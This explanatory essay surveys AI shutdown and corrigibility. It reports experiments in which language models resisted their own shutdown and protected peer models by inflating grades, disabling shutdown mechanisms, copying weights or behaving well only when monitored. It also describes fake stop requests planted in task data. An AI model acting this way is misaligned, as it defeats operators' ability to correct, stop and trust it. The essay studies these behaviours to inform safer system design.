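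- Whenever a system switched itself off, its developers might simply make the inner sandbox stronger and try again.

Goldstein and Robinson also consider whether such a system would manipulate people into switching it off, but argue that this problem is not so serious.

Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous system, but the proof needs four strong assumptions. Every dangerous set of abilities must have a weaker version that is enough to open the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system with abilities between those two levels before they build the dangerous one. This intermediate system must press the switch immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems.

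The risk of starting other systems is especially relevant to an orchestrator, which already has a tool for starting subagents. An orchestrator whose goal was to stay off could use that tool to start a subagent that stops anyone from switching the orchestrator back on.

### Stopping halfway through a job

A subsystem that accepts shutdown can still cause harm if it stops at the wrong moment. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent constructing a building. If it gives up control of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it takes down everything it has started, some of its parts will have to keep working for hours or days. A crane holding a beam over a street should probably lower the beam before it stops. A subagent that has withdrawn money from one account but not yet deposited it in another should finish the transfer or reverse it.

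Engineers therefore need to write a shutdown routine for each kind of part, like the backup controller that brakes the tea robot. The part should not be able to control whether the routine runs. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) lists common recommendations for agent design, including shutdown mechanisms that do not depend on the agent's own reasoning.

Passing a stop command down through the system also takes time. In Holtman's factory, the main agent tells the second assembly line to stop only after people have pressed the button, and the line makes ten more petrol cars before it responds. If the command had to pass through three levels with the same delay at each, the line would make thirty. The order in which parts stop matters too. If engineers switch off a robot's perception before its arm, the arm may finish its movement without detecting who is in the way.

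Holtman suggests replacing the stop signal with a signal that permits the agent to keep running. People would run an operations centre that regularly sends the agent a permission message signed with a secret key, and the agent would shut down if the messages stopped. Blocking the signal would then stop the agent, so to avoid shutdown the agent would have to forge the signature or steal the key. Engineers could give each part its own such check, so that people would not have to rely on the planner to pass on a shutdown order.

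A network fault would also stop the crane, so its shutdown routine would have to be safe at any moment, even with a beam in the air. If the crane needs 40 seconds to lower a beam, it will keep moving for 40 seconds after it detects that the messages have stopped. Engineers would also have to prevent the planner from building or starting parts without the check.

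## Do today's models accept being switched off, or switching off another?

The theory of corrigibility describes idealised agents, but researchers can also interrupt a language model during a task and record what it does. A subagent has to stop when someone with authority tells it to. An orchestrator must also be willing to stop its subagents, and a model that reliably stops when told may not be willing to stop another model.

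### Palisade's maths problems

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

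In this version, nobody had told the models whether stopping mattered more than finishing the task. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if this interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

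Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained the models' resistance to shutdown. When they told three models that shutdown took priority and explained what complying would involve, the resistance disappeared. It did not return when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small replication with OpenAI's o4-mini. When the prompt simply told the model to allow the shutdown, it resisted in about 15% of 100 runs. With DeepMind's wording, it resisted in none of 100 runs, though a true rate of up to about 3% could still produce that result.

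Both teams think the models were mainly trying to finish the task, not to survive. They differ more over how reassuring this is. If a clear instruction is enough to prevent resistance, operators can put one in every prompt. But if instrumental convergence holds, an agent can resist shutdown without a lasting wish to survive. Operators also can't be sure in advance which wording will work, as the results for Grok 4 show.

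Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task, in which stopping the model was not needed to prevent serious harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to infer that models in general would resist a shutdown meant to prevent a catastrophe.

Other dramatic results also depended on how the prompts were worded. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a DeepMind study of earlier experiments in which models used blackmail and similar methods to avoid shutdown. The study traced this behaviour largely to prompts that stressed the goal's importance. Without such language, the risk fell to almost nothing, and DeepMind found that companies almost never use it in their own prompts. However, an orchestrator could stress the goal when briefing its subagents, even if no one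 had decided that it should.

### A stop request that the agent can check

An agent may also carry on because it suspects a trick. Files and web pages can contain fake instructions, so an agent that obeyed every message telling it to stop would be easy to sabotage. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, therefore gave agents a way to check who had sent the request. Their method turns any recording of an agent at work into a shutdown test:

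1. The researchers record an agent working on a task, or take an existing recording.
2. They cut the recording at some point and insert a stop request.
3. The model under test receives everything up to that point and replies. It can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature.
4. If the model asks for the check, a separate program returns the result, and the model then has to decide what to do.

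The model may stop without checking. If it tries to go on working, the system records the attempt but doesn't carry it out.

Biyani and colleagues wrote six requests, each with an explicit order to stop:

- a plain instruction to stop now
- an emergency halt from a human overseer
- a production failure that needs the agent's computing resources
- a shutdown signal from an automatic scheduler
- a notice that the team behind the task has cancelled it
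- a warning that the agent has used 95% of its token budget.

They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified consists of faults in real software, Terminal-Bench 2 consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains recordings of developers working with coding agents. With six requests and ten interruption points per task, this came to 63,000 planned tests. The table gives the share of replies in which the model postponed, refused or tried to keep working:

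| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

No model complied every time, but four of the seven came close. Grok 4.6 complied far more often here than Grok 4 had in Palisade's test, but the two tests differ too much to show that the newer model is easier to stop.

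These rates leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued, such as empty or malformed ones. DeepSeek gave a valid stop in only 71.5% of its Terminal-Bench replies, and another 20% contained no usable decision. An operator waiting for confirmation would not know whether the agent had stopped after one of these replies.

The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In these tests, they counted every reply that was not a valid stop as a failure, so a fair comparison has to count the main results the same way. In the last column below, the stop request was a fake one hidden in data the agent read during its task, and the right response was to ignore it. All figures are for Terminal-Bench.

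| Model | No valid stop, with check | No valid stop, without check | Stopped by a fake, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

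Six of the seven models stopped more reliably when they could check whether the request was genuine. When they couldn't check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most often also tended to obey fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 96% of the genuine requests and most of the fake ones, while Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests but also failed to stop for almost a quarter of the genuine ones.

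Newer models are not always easier to stop. Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models the plain instruction to stop, without a signature check, on 50 SWE-bench tasks. Fifteen failed to stop in 10% of the tasks or fewer. Claude Opus 5 stopped every time, but Claude Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of the tasks, compared with 8% for the older Opus 4.5.

### Why the agents carried on

A separate model sorted the main failures by the reason the agent gave. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the agents that carried on called the request suspicious. Most of these cases came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check before dismissing a request as suspicious. On SWE-chat, the most common reason was that the task came first (26%). On SWE-bench, just over half gave no reason, and 14% said they had nearly finished.

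Kimi K3 responded to one token-budget warning by planning to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another test, it confirmed that the request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished work. In all three collections, agents resisted least when the task had been cancelled. A cancelled task leaves nothing to finish, so this fits the view that unfinished work causes much of the resistance, although the six requests also differed in other ways.

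Some failures look more like mistakes than resistance. Qwen failed to obey 18% of the plain instructions on SWE-chat. But the sorting model labelled failures on that request across all seven models, and in nearly half of them the agent accepted the order and then chose the command for postponing it.

Agents sometimes failed even after the program had checked the signature and told them the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, these cases made up 61% of failures, partly because agents asked for the check so often. Qwen failed in 5.4% of cases with confirmation and 12.3% of cases without it. Agents chose whether to check, so the difference does not prove that checking made them more compliant.

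A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Biyani and colleagues had two other models rate how likely each transcript was to come from a test, from 0 to 1, but did not ask the agents whether they had noticed. SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 with it, while both benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher with the request. Transcripts of real use in a reference set averaged 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked much like ordinary work to the two rating models, though the agents might still have recognised them as tests.

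ShutdownMod also measures only what an agent does after it receives a shutdown request, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would get a perfect score. The agents' goals came from their prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how a model that had learned a different goal in training would behave.

### When the task means shutting down another model

An orchestrator with authority over subagents may have to shut one down or recommend its shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tests whether eight models will do this: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

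In six scenarios, each model worked for a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. In some, it had to grade another model's work, which was so poor that an honest grade would get that model shut down. In others, it managed files on a server that was about to close, and following its instructions would mean the other model's weights were lost. Nobody asked it to protect the other model. It learned from company records or its own stored memories how well the two had worked together, summarized as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

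All eight models sometimes protected another model. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or graded honestly only when they believed someone was monitoring them. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the other model was a trusted partner, and in 35% when it was an uncooperative one. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97% of trials.

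The two Claude models often refused the task openly. Kahn reports that Haiku 4.5 called the shutdown "unethical" and argued that the other model deserved an appeal first. An open refusal still interferes with oversight, but it lets the person in charge find someone else to do the job, whereas an inflated grade leaves them believing that the failing model works.

Models also responded differently to their own shutdown when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when it worked alone and 31% when it had a peer. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports the same pattern in a separate experiment, with the rate of self-preservation rising from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. A developer who tests a model alone could therefore badly underestimate how often it will resist shutdown when it works with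 other models.

### Solidarity or something simpler

Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes the researchers' suggestion that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". They also suggest role-playing and patterns copied from human writing as possible causes. Dawn Song, who led the work, told Kahn that the team did not know the cause, but argued that the practical risk was the same regardless.

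Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, who did not take part in the study, urged caution about the idea of "a kind of model solidarity", according to The Slop's *AI models deceive, protect their own kind*. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a later replication by another group, supports his caution. It replaced the failing model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, the rate of misbehaviour did not differ significantly between the human and AI versions. A reluctance to harm colleagues of any kind explains this result much more easily than loyalty to other AI systems does.

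In a replication with five of the original models, protection again usually increased with trust, but the size of the effect was less stable. Results for GPT-5.2 and Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed something behind its interface. The study's most striking rates may therefore not describe the model that customers use today.

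Kimi K3, a newer model, also copied its peer's weights in some runs, and in most of those runs it acknowledged in its written reasoning that this conflicted with its instructions. With more reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash protected its peer more often, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 did so less often, and Kimi K3 showed no clear pattern.

The replicators also tested OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish versions from successive stages of training. The rates of the four kinds of misbehaviour added up to 16.3 percentage points at the first stage tested and 15.1 at the last. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who tracked only weight copying would have concluded that training had largely solved the problem.

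A reader of the replication complained that the results were very hard to interpret without the transcripts. The scenarios also make the relationship unusually prominent, since few companies keep trust scores for pairs of AI agents. Potter and colleagues partly address this artificiality by running the file-copying scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools that companies use to run agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the weights there too, though the company and its files were still invented.

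Explicit instructions helped in the dispute over Palisade's tests, but it is less clear how much they would help here. The same team added such instructions in later experiments, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models in defiance of user instructions*, along with scenarios in which saving the peer would harm its human partner.

### If one model holds the switch for others

With a signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped when told to, but it often saved another model from deletion against its instructions. Engineers choosing an orchestrator therefore need to test separately whether a model will accept its own shutdown and whether it will carry out another model's.

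They can also avoid giving one model the whole job. In the grading scenarios, the model could work out that a low grade would lead to a shutdown. If one model grades the work without being told what the grade is for, and an ordinary program applies the threshold, the grader has less reason to cheat. It may still guess the purpose, so people would need to check some of its grades against the work itself. A grader also doesn't need access to the settings and files that would let it disable a shutdown mechanism or copy weights, so withholding that access helps too.

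Signed stop orders sent directly to every subagent would bypass an orchestrator that resists stopping, but the more subagents there are, the more likely it is that at least one fails to stop. Across the seven models, 96.7% of tests on SWE-chat produced a valid stop. If eight subagents each stopped at that rate and failed independently, all eight would stop at the first request only 76% of the time. A backup that cuts off the subagents' computing power would not need their cooperation, but it could leave work half done.

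These rates don't apply to a gripping skill or a critic, because neither can read a stop request or a record of past cooperation. Engineers would have to test such parts by interrupting them during training and measuring whether their behaviour changes. For example, they could repeatedly stop a tea-carrying robot in the hallway and count how often it later takes the detour through the winter garden.

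The peer-preservation scenarios also leave out a planner's most direct reason to keep a part running, which is that it needs the part to finish its task, as a house-building planner needs its crane. The models in those scenarios did not need the other model to finish their own task.
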